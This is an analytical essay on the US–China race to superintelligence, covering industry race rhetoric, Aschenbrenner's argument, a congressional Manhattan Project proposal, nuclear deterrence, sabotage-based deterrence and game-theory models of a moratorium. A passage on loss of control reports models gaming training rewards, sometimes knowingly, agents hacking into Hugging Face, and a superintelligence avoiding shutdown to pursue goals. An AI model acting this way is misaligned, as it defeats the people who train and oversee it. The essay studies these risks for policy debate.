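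In an essay published on 10 August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that controls on chips had been "successful for slowing the progress of foreign labs", according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* (2026). Meta gives models away but buys its chips, so it can support chip controls without losing sales. Anthropic, which does not release its model weights (the files that make up a trained model), likewise favoured export limits on some weights.

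Zuckerberg also wanted faster construction of power plants and data centres, and warned that heavy regulation could hand the advantage to authoritarian countries, according to Khaosod English's *What did Mark Zuckerberg said in his 6,500-word AI manifesto?* (2026). He thinks infrastructure is harder to build in the United States than in China. That is a good reason to speed up permits, but a much weaker reason to avoid other regulation, such as safety tests that would delay a release by a few weeks.

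In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg mostly discusses civilian uses of superintelligence. He wants to give everyone a personal assistant, a tutor and tools for starting a business. If Meta is building these, it has a reason to pursue superintelligence even without military customers. He also argues that concentrated power is dangerous and that safety depends on a balance of power, which is hard to reconcile with wanting one group of countries to keep its lead.

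### Who tells the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who considers the race to superintelligence largely an American one, and three co-authors have written a paper on how the technology industry has used the idea of a race. They trace what companies and investors have said about China since 2017 in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and connect those statements with the policies the speakers wanted. One co-author wrote the Transformer article, drawing heavily on the paper and describing it as forthcoming.

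The fear of losing to China began with a 2017 Chinese government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American companies soon began using that fear when they lobbied. In 2018, when senators questioned Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill to require safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

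*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often described relations between countries as hostile competition. They also linked unrestricted AI development with American values, a link that several senators then adopted. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* lists earlier laws that the industry opposed on similar grounds, including a federal data protection law and antitrust reforms, both of which had little to do with weapons.

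This is good evidence that companies use the race to get what they want, but weaker evidence that the race is *largely* their story. To establish that, researchers would have to compare the industry's influence with that of generals, politicians and journalists. A history of the industry's own statements cannot provide that comparison or show which speakers believed what they said. Transformer also names several promoters of the idea who did not obviously stand to profit, including Biden administration officials who feared that China would reach AGI first, and researchers at RAND and Georgetown University. A foundation now called Coefficient Giving funded both institutions. It is also Transformer's main funder, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The article discloses all these ties.

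### Evidence from outside the companies

AI companies benefit from their claims about China, but those claims can still be true, so they need to be checked against independent evidence.

AI companies sometimes cite evidence about China that outsiders cannot verify. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that people in China had used its models in apparent influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, treats this as proof that Beijing is interfering in the dispute over data centres. He may be right, but OpenAI wants those data centres built, and outsiders cannot inspect its users' accounts.

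Patents are a more neutral measure, though easy to misread. According to *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026), China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United States granted 48,197. The gap reflects China's larger number of patents overall, which was almost four times the US total. AI made up about a fifth of all patents in both countries. The United States remained clearly ahead in language technology, the field closest to frontier models. The paper concludes that competition is intensifying, a much weaker claim than that China is racing to build superintelligence.

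Evidence of the rivalry also comes from outside the AI companies. The PLA's requests for American chips show that it wants better AI, and the British government's tests of Chinese models show that Chinese developers are only months behind the American leaders. *The Great AI Game*, by the Austrian research institute oiip, goes further and calls the contest between the two countries "genuinely first-past-the-post". Yet it also finds that open models consistently catch up with the frontier within months, which one wouldn't expect if the first to arrive won everything.

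There is little independent evidence that the Chinese state is leading a race to superintelligence. Chan testified that Beijing is not aiming for AGI, and Transformer adds that the government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project would have to do. The rivalry with China is real, but some of the companies' arguments depend on a more extreme version of it than outsiders can confirm. A country that is several months ahead in a long commercial and military competition can afford to pay for copyrighted books, though it might feel unable to if it believed that a few months would decide the outcome.

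Talk of an AI race can also change what China does. Contributors to a Cambridge project directed by Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, warn that the idea of an arms race could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Samm Sacks of New America saw a small example in Shanghai in July 2025, at a conference that coincided with the release of the Action Plan. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

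## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress proposed a national programme to build AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The proposal was more direct than the request AI companies made to the White House in March 2025 for help staying ahead of China. It comes closer than any other prominent American proposal to treating AGI as a weapon that the state should order and pay for. The commission explained little of its reasoning, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a much fuller military argument for racing in June 2024.

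### Aschenbrenner's argument

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner reasoned roughly as follows:

1. AI will speed up AI research. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run vast numbers of them day and night. Systems at about the human level could become far more capable within months.
2. A short lead will therefore become a huge one. The same automated researchers could fit a century of military invention into less than a decade, and robots could mass-produce the results.
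3. The lead will defeat even nuclear deterrence. The leading country could find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons, or shoot down any that its rival launched.
4. An authoritarian winner would be a disaster. A dictator could replace soldiers and police, who sometimes rebel, with obedient machines, and might then rule indefinitely.

He concluded that the United States and its allies must win, preferably by about two years. A country only two months ahead would risk losing its lead if it stopped to check that its systems were safe. Once its victory was certain, the United States would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits if China accepted limits on dangerous technology.

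Aschenbrenner illustrated the second step with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. The coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, a lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. The war shows what better technology can achieve, but the coalition had spent years building those weapons and training people to use them, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

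The first step has some support. Rendall and colleagues see possible early signs of it in the large share of AI engineering that AI coding agents now do. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would be advancing over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are opinions about an unprecedented event, but few of the respondents had a military programme to promote.

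The second step depends on how quickly a country can turn ideas into equipment. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, suppliers, trained units and thousands of small decisions that people disagree about. Aschenbrenner argues that robots will build the factories, but someone must first build enough robots to do that.

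A rival could also catch up by stealing American technology. Aschenbrenner himself thought that Chinese spies could easily take the key methods, or even finished models, from American laboratories unless those laboratories greatly improved their security. If he was right, a faster American programme without those improvements would give China more to steal.

### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally proposed that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal appeared in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the Commission's annual report. According to MeriTalk, it was the top one of the Commission's 32 recommendations. Congress created the Commission to advise it on how trade with China affects American security, and leaders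 of both parties choose its members.

The Commission wanted Congress to let the government sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence purchasing. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, so the project could have received chips or electrical equipment before ordinary customers. The Commission did not say what the programme should cost, which agency should run it or when it should finish.

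The proposal defined AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is much more than AGI usually means and close to superintelligence. The wording may not have had much scrutiny. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a commentary on the recommendation, quotes a version in which AGI would "usurp" the sharpest minds.

The Commission's evidence showed a serious technological rivalry, but little of it concerned AGI, which its survey of AI competition did not discuss. The Commission found the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. One estimate put Chinese companies about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Alibaba's chairman thought Chinese AI developers were at least two years behind their American peers. China was gaining in talent. Its share of the top 2 percent of AI researchers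 rose from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 65 to 57 percent.

The military evidence was thinner. The PLA awarded almost 2,000 contracts between April and November 2020, of which 119 were directly related to AI. Autonomous vehicles made up 38 percent of these, and intelligence and surveillance 17 percent. The Commission acknowledged that the figures were old and excluded classified work. It also reported that party leaders might be reluctant to let machines influence command decisions.

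The Commission's main argument for urgency was that whoever leads in technologies with a first-mover advantage will "tip the balance of power in its favor". This resembles Aschenbrenner's second step, but the Commission gave no evidence that AGI is such a technology. It also noted that national security probably needs only a fraction of the AI computing that commercial customers will want, which would make the government a minor customer in the industry it would lead under the proposal.

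The recommendation came from a commission, not the armed forces. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, the company that built Maven. His position does not discredit the proposal, but he is another example of someone close to a supplier calling for military demand. Congress has not publicly funded the programme. The closest it has come was a year later, when it required the Pentagon to form a committee on AGI but provided no money to build anything.

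### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

Aschenbrenner's third step matters most to the military argument. It holds only if superintelligence can take away a rival's second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy some of the attacker's cities.

Fearon illustrates this with North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by a country with thousands more warheads. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which even the side with the weaker army can keep raising the risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may win. An AI that doubled the American economy every few years would not change this.

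#### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Aschenbrenner expects AI to improve sensors and the analysis of their data enough to locate road-mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. He also imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear weapons.

An attacker would have to combine sonar, satellite images and radio signals into one picture, keep it accurate, and then destroy every submarine, launcher and bomber almost simultaneously. One surviving submarine could destroy several cities. If there are 100 targets and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the probability of destroying them all is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. Raising the chance for each target to 99.9 percent raises that probability to about 90 percent, which still leaves roughly one chance in ten of retaliation.

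Fearon doubts that any leader could know these percentages, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. A superintelligent adviser would have the same problem, since it could run simulations but not check their assumptions. The RAND researcher Edward Geist, whom Fearon cites, argues that combining the sensor data may be beyond any possible computer. The defender can also make that task harder by adding decoys.

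Fearon suggests several other countermeasures. Commanders could decide where to send their forces by tossing coins in private, which even a superintelligence could not predict without seeing the coins. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. States could also hide weapons on the seabed. Russia has developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

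An attacker might avoid having to find every weapon by hacking, either to cut leaders off from their nuclear forces or to disable the weapons themselves. Fearon argues that most such damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could isolate its nuclear systems from other networks more strictly and protect the remaining radio links with printed code tables. Fearon would be surprised if engineers could not secure those links, but he does not prove that they can. AI models have become much better at hacking since he wrote, so this part of his case most needs checking. The models have succeeded in British tests, but those tests imitated company networks that nobody was defending, so they do not settle whether a defender could secure its nuclear systems.

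#### Near-perfect missile defence

Aschenbrenner cites Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel, in which defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles and drones. He suggests that robot factories could one day produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. A 99 percent interception rate is excellent against conventional explosives, but it would still let through three of 300 nuclear warheads.

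Fearon expects states to get past better defences by building missiles that change course unpredictably and surrounding them with cheap decoys. They could also smuggle in a small nuclear bomb, just as smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them. Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. A perfect defence would have to cover every such route, and Fearon thinks nothing short of near-universal mind control could guarantee that.

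These countermeasures may be inexpensive but risky. A bomb hidden in a rival's city could fall into the wrong hands, and its discovery might start the war it was supposed to prevent. Fearon concedes that efforts to restore deterrence could be expensive and create new dangers.

#### Which side could adapt faster?

Timing matters because navies take years to build submarines, while Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of even a few months could be decisive. If the leader could deploy new weapons before its rival adapted, deterrence might fail in the meantime. But the leader would have to build sensors and weapons on an enormous scale, while the rival would only need to keep some of its own weapons safe. The rival could start by sending more submarines to sea and scattering its launchers. Fearon's argument is strong if the AI has to rely on today's factories, but weaker if it has robot factories that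 rapidly build more robot factories, which nobody has yet made.

Rendall and colleagues object that people may be no better at predicting what superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal than gorillas are at predicting how humans could defeat them. They think Fearon treats a threat as unlikely because it is hard to imagine. Fearon limits the abilities analysts may attribute to AI because, if they could assume any ability that physics allows, no policy could protect against AI and nobody could trust even their own government with it. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says it is "certainly possible" that superintelligence will provide a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems. That is a reasonable description of the present evidence, and much more cautious than Aschenbrenner's prediction that "it would simply be no contest".

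#### Fear of a breakthrough

Leaders might go to war over an AGI breakthrough that would never have worked. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same Perry World House collection as Fearon, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close it really is. A government that expected a rival's AGI to disarm it might attack the rival's laboratories, data centres, chip factories or power supply. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and another contributor to the collection, thinks the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming even if the government had incomplete information. He notes that the Cold War powers had years to work out how to avoid a nuclear war, whereas the balance in AI can change within weeks or months.

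Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely in peacetime. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons a government might hold back. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, a race would also add to the tension over the island, where the two countries might already fight.

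China's leaders may not expect an American superintelligence to oust the Communist Party or end China's status as a great power, and IAPS treats that expectation as a separate premise that needs its own evidence. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case an attack would be counterproductive.

Fearon's view of the technology and Brundage's view of the danger could both be right. If deterrence would survive superintelligence, the world becomes safer as more leaders believe that it would. An American government that justified a race by promising to defeat nuclear deterrence would lead them to believe that deterrence would fail.

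### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against a race to superintelligence using the assumptions that motivate it. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A rival that saw the United States approaching such an advantage would then have a strong reason to attack first. A system able to defeat a great power would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to keep control. If they did keep control, whoever commanded the system could use it against American democracy as well as China.

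Katzke and Futerman argue that, on these assumptions, the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back and races only because it fears the other will not. Reliable inspections could solve this dilemma by removing that fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does.

Together, Katzke and Futerman's argument and Fearon's imply that a crash programme is much less urgent if superintelligence cannot defeat nuclear deterrence, and gives China a reason to attack if it can. Aschenbrenner largely accepts the second point. He predicts "tremendous" incentives for first strikes and expects countries to try to disable each other's computing clusters, but hopes that the American lead will be so large that rivals see no point in resisting.

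The trap works only if China recognises the danger in time. A government that learned of an American superintelligence only after it was built could do little about it. Someone who wanted to race might therefore prefer to do so secretly, but the Commission's proposal was public from the start.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues identify three ways a race could go wrong. One is that the United States might lose, since at most one country can win, spies might wipe out an American lead, and a careful developer could fall behind a reckless one. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. The risk of losing is the least persuasive of their three objections, because a country that does not race might also be overtaken.

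Their second danger is war, which could start for reasons besides fear of a disarming strike. A race would push armed forces to automate more decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, and a weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might want something similar. Uncertainty about who is ahead could also lead two governments into a confrontation in which each believes it is stronger. For example, one might not know that the other had already broken into its networks.

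The third danger, that people might lose control of AI altogether, has no close precedent in earlier arms races. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for results, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn the rewards. Rendall and colleagues cite METR, which evaluates AI models, as evidence that some models do this knowingly. In August 2026 METR published its investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A superintelligence could harm people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, and people might be in the way.

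The paper acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely this is. It quotes a 2023 review whose author found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. The paper argues that a real chance of an irreversible disaster is enough reason for a government not to adopt a policy that leaves less time to prevent it.

Aschenbrenner used the same danger to argue for racing, because a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety. This plan requires the country's leaders to choose to pause, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. It also requires China to let the United States win and then accept its terms. If the race provoked China into greater efforts, the United States might not have a two-year lead.

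A crash national programme would add to the competitive pressure that can already lead companies to cut corners on safety. Brundage reported in 2025 that outside experts typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas companies had once held some models back for many months. He attributed the change partly to better procedures and partly to competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

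### If only one side holds back

Supporters of racing argue, in their best reply, that a country that restrains itself may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. Situational Awareness supports this by comparing arms reduction with complete disarmament. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reduce their arsenals because each would keep thousands of warheads, so a cheat who secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little. If both had agreed to keep none, a cheat with a handful of bombs could have threatened the other with destruction. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement on superintelligence would be like complete disarmament, because a secret programme that got a few months ahead could win everything. He therefore calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful".

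His critics accept part of this. Rendall and colleagues do not know whether inspectors could verify an agreement or whether governments would let them try. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Brundage is more optimistic about the next few years. Large data centres are hard to hide, and outsiders can track advanced chips to some extent because few companies make them. But a country can rent computers abroad, and he doubts that visible signs alone would show whether a data centre was doing civilian or military work.

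Aschenbrenner's reply depends on the same assumption as the rest of his argument, that a few months could decide everything. If Fearon is right that a nuclear state can protect itself even after falling behind, a country would gain much less by cheating, and an agreement would be easier to keep. The reply is also weaker if China is not racing, and the public evidence is inconclusive on whether it is.

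A government could protect its laboratories from spies and pay for safety research without announcing a race. Rendall and colleagues suggest giving useful safety methods to rivals even if they offer nothing in return, since no country benefits when another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Sharing is harder with AI because some methods that make a model more obedient also make it more useful. Advocates of a ban or of deterrence by sabotage instead try to make it dangerous or pointless for anyone to go ahead alone.

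### How AGI differs from the bomb

Scientists urged President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would do so first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that the German programme was far behind, but the Americans continued. They tested a bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan in August. The Soviet Union, with help from its spies, tested one four years later. People who favour a race to AGI can point out that the United States won, while their critics can respond that Germany was far behind and that the American monopoly was short.

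| | Manhattan Project | The Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | AI that surpasses the best human minds at every task | Faster scientific research with the help of AI |
| Run by | US Army | Not stated | Department of Energy |
| Customer | The US government alone | Not stated | Mainly government laboratories and their partners |
| Secrecy | Nearly total | Not stated | Public, with protection for sensitive data |

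The Army kept the original Manhattan Project so secret that most of its workers did not know what they were making. AI companies could hardly work that way while selling their latest models to the public and hiring researchers from each other. Their largest data centres are also easy to see. A government could impose secrecy anyway, but it would lose outside testers who might notice a dangerous fault. Secrecy might not stop spies either. According to RAND research that Brundage cites, the leading AI companies were years away from reliable protection against the most capable state hackers.

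The US government was the only legal buyer of the atomic bomb, so it decided how many to make and could have ended the work by withdrawing its money. If it cancelled an AGI programme, AI companies would still have their commercial customers and investors. Public money might help them go faster, but paying part of the bill would not by itself give the government the power to stop them.

The Army's scientists also had a fixed goal. By the end of 1942 they knew they needed enough uranium-235 or plutonium and a way to bring it together very quickly, and one test showed that they had succeeded. Officials ordered to win a race to AGI might disagree about whether they had won, because no single test could show that a machine surpasses the most capable people at every task, and a slightly better model would always be a few months away.

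### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, almost exactly a year after the Commission's recommendation. The order describes the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, whose laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began as part of the original project, runs it.

The mission directs the department to connect its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and automated laboratories in a single system. Researchers can then train models for particular sciences and use AI agents to test hypotheses. Despite the comparison, the mission is not a programme to build AGI. Trump gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 problems, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and computer chips, and 270 days to try to show that the system could help with one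 of them.

The Commission wanted the government to pay companies to create a new kind of AI, whereas the Genesis Mission mainly uses AI as a tool for making other discoveries. The order contains no DX rating for AI supplies and no new money, which only Congress could provide. It has a military side, because the Department of Energy maintains American nuclear weapons and the order lists national security among its aims. Better chips could also help companies trying to build AGI.

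In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. These four companies had developed their models for other customers before the mission existed.

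## Proposals to deter or ban the building of superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to overpower even a nuclear-armed rival, and concluded that the United States should build it first. Others expect the same but conclude that governments should stop anyone from building it, which they could do by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close or by agreeing on a ban. Armed forces matter to both plans, because they might have to carry out the sabotage, and a ban might deny them abilities they want.

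### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another through the threat of sabotage. Under this arrangement, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect one of them to disable its project first. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side dared to attack because the other could still destroy it. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, the Pentagon contractor, when the paper was published.

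A rival has a reason to attack a superintelligence project whether or not the developers keep control of their AI. Losing control may endanger every country, while keeping it may let the developers dictate terms to every other country. The threat of attack is mutual because it applies to both American and Chinese projects.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not name an exact point at which a rival should act. The clearest warning sign in their account is an "intelligence recursion", their name for the fully automated AI research that Aschenbrenner also expected. Even if automation made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. A rival would want to strike before the process was well under way, because by then it might be too late.

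It could start with mild measures and go further if they failed:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
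| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of attack should be credible because attacking an AI project is much easier than protecting one. No current defence can reliably shield an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying it could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so engineers may not be able to tell covert sabotage from bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote this in 2025, before AI models became good enough at hacking to take over whole test networks.

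Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want American laboratories to have enough security to stop terrorists, but not the defences against Chinese spies that Aschenbrenner wanted. They think trying to keep out a superpower would take years, drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies and alarm Beijing. If they are right, some exposure to foreign spies is useful, because a rival that can see what a laboratory is doing has less reason to be alarmed.

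"Superintelligence Strategy" also claims that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Its historical examples give this claim only limited support. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, set back Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

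### Detection, red lines and escalation

A state can only sabotage a project in time if it knows how far the project has progressed. Satellites can show a data centre's size but not whether its chips are being used to run existing models for customers or to develop the next one, and a crucial advance may be a few lines of code. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI developers is easy, and that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. They add that a state able to threaten sabotage can demand inspections, so it need not rely on spying alone. Their reply is strong while frontier AI depends on a few huge sites, but becomes weaker if better methods let developers do the same work at smaller ones.

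Sabotage may also achieve less than the comparison with nuclear war implies. A nuclear strike does lasting damage, but a company whose training run fails still has its researchers, its methods and perhaps a backup, and could start again within months. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the stand-off to postpone superintelligence, and do not want the stand-off to last for decades. They hope states will use the time to agree on inspections and then develop more capable AI openly.

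Red lines are harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons. Everyone would recognise a nuclear explosion, but AI coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, and research may become fully automatic gradually. A government that set its threshold too low would treat ordinary commercial data centres as targets, while one that set it too high might act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that this is a "wicked" problem, one with no final solution. They want governments to say which attacks they consider more serious than others, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. That would help governments respond to a dangerous project, but they would still have to decide which projects are dangerous.

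The greatest danger is escalation. The unpredictability that hides real sabotage could also make an accidental failure look like an attack, and the supposed victim might retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building large data centres far from cities and developing more kinds of cyberattack, so that a government need not resort to missiles. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002 to build such defences.

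These measures should make a war less likely, but they all assume that leaders recognise a threat of sabotage and respond calmly. A government that regards superintelligence as science fiction might not expect an attack and could see one as unprovoked aggression.

Although MAIM is meant to discourage superintelligence, it could also give the NSA and its Chinese counterparts another reason to want better frontier models. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would need tools for breaking into AI laboratories, and the best tools may be AI models that can hack.

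### When racing pays

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities", such as hacking and acting without human direction. This is close to the popular claim that military demand drives the race. Evidence of such demand is strong for hacking, since the NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the Pentagon's ban on the company, but much weaker for superintelligence, since neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese military has published a request for it. Even without military demand, a state might race because it feared that a rival would.

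A small example with invented numbers illustrates why. Suppose that a state can race alone. It gains W if it succeeds and loses L in a catastrophe, which has probability q. If it stays out, it neither gains nor loses. The expected value of racing is:

(1 − q)W − qL

The state's expected gain from racing is positive only while the risk of catastrophe, q, is below W/(W + L). With W = 10 and L = 90, that threshold is 10 percent. The state races if the risk is 5 percent, because it can expect to gain 5, but stays out if the risk is 20 percent, because it can expect to lose 10.

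Now add a rival, and keep the risk at 20 percent. Suppose that two racing states are equally likely to win, that losing the race costs 10, and that the risk is the same whether one state races or both do. The first state can expect these results:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −26 |
| State races | −10 | −18 |

Both states do best if neither races, and neither gains by racing if it trusts the other to hold back. But if the rival races, holding back no longer prevents a catastrophe and also lets the rival win, so the state loses less by racing too. Racing and holding back are equally good for a state when the chance that its rival will race is 10/18, or about 56 percent. If a state believes the chance is higher than that, it does better by racing, even though it would hold back if it expected its rival to do the same.

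Verification matters because it can reduce each state's fear that the other will race. If inspectors could convince each state that the other was only 20 percent likely to race, both would hold back. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman think the United States and China face this trust dilemma.

If the states put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent, they would need a penalty for racing as well as inspections. Each would gain by racing even if it were certain that the other had stopped, although both would be worse off if both raced. Suppose a rival has probability d of detecting the project and disabling it in time, which would leave the racing state with a payoff of −10. Racing alone then yields 5(1 − d) − 10d, which falls to zero when d is one third. The threat of sabotage could therefore deter a state even if the sabotage were not certain to succeed, provided it came early enough.

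The example probably understates the risk of joining the race, because it leaves out any danger added by a second hurried project. If that project raised the risk from 20 percent to about 29 percent, a state would do no better by joining the race than by letting its rival build superintelligence alone.

### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops this reasoning more fully. It aims to answer critics who say a moratorium is hopeless because each state would always do better by continuing. Two of the seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

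In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. The more capable state is more likely to win, but luck also affects the outcome, and racing improves a state's chances against one that pauses. A safe win is worth 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets something between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the benefit the winner keeps. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both states suffer a loss of C. C can be greater than 1, because human extinction would be much worse than failing to win.

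Roussel and colleagues take the 15 percent figure from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Fifteen percent is therefore a reasonable figure to try, but one several times higher or lower would also be consistent with the surveys.

The model has four possible results, which the authors call worlds:

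- In *Preemption*, both states race because they fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe.
- In *Trust*, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both states find the danger so great that they pause anyway.
- In *Subversion*, the leading state pauses, but the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake.

For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas put the boundaries at these values of C:

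| Situation | Pausing together is stable above | Pausing pays even if the rival races above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, luck matters little | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 30 percent, luck matters little | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first situation, the states can keep a mutual pause only if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Anyone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone would put this ratio far higher. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in the world of Trust, where they may pause or race depending on what each expects of the other. Pausing becomes easier if the loser of the race also benefits or if neither state can be confident of winning.

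A large gap between the states causes a different problem. Suppose that the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, that the winner takes everything and that luck matters little. The leader would then pause once C passed about 1.4, even if its rival was racing, but the weaker state would keep racing until C reached 3.6. In practice, though, it is hard to imagine an American president pausing while China raced. The result also suggests that an agreement has to offer something to the weaker state, because it has more to gain from a gamble.

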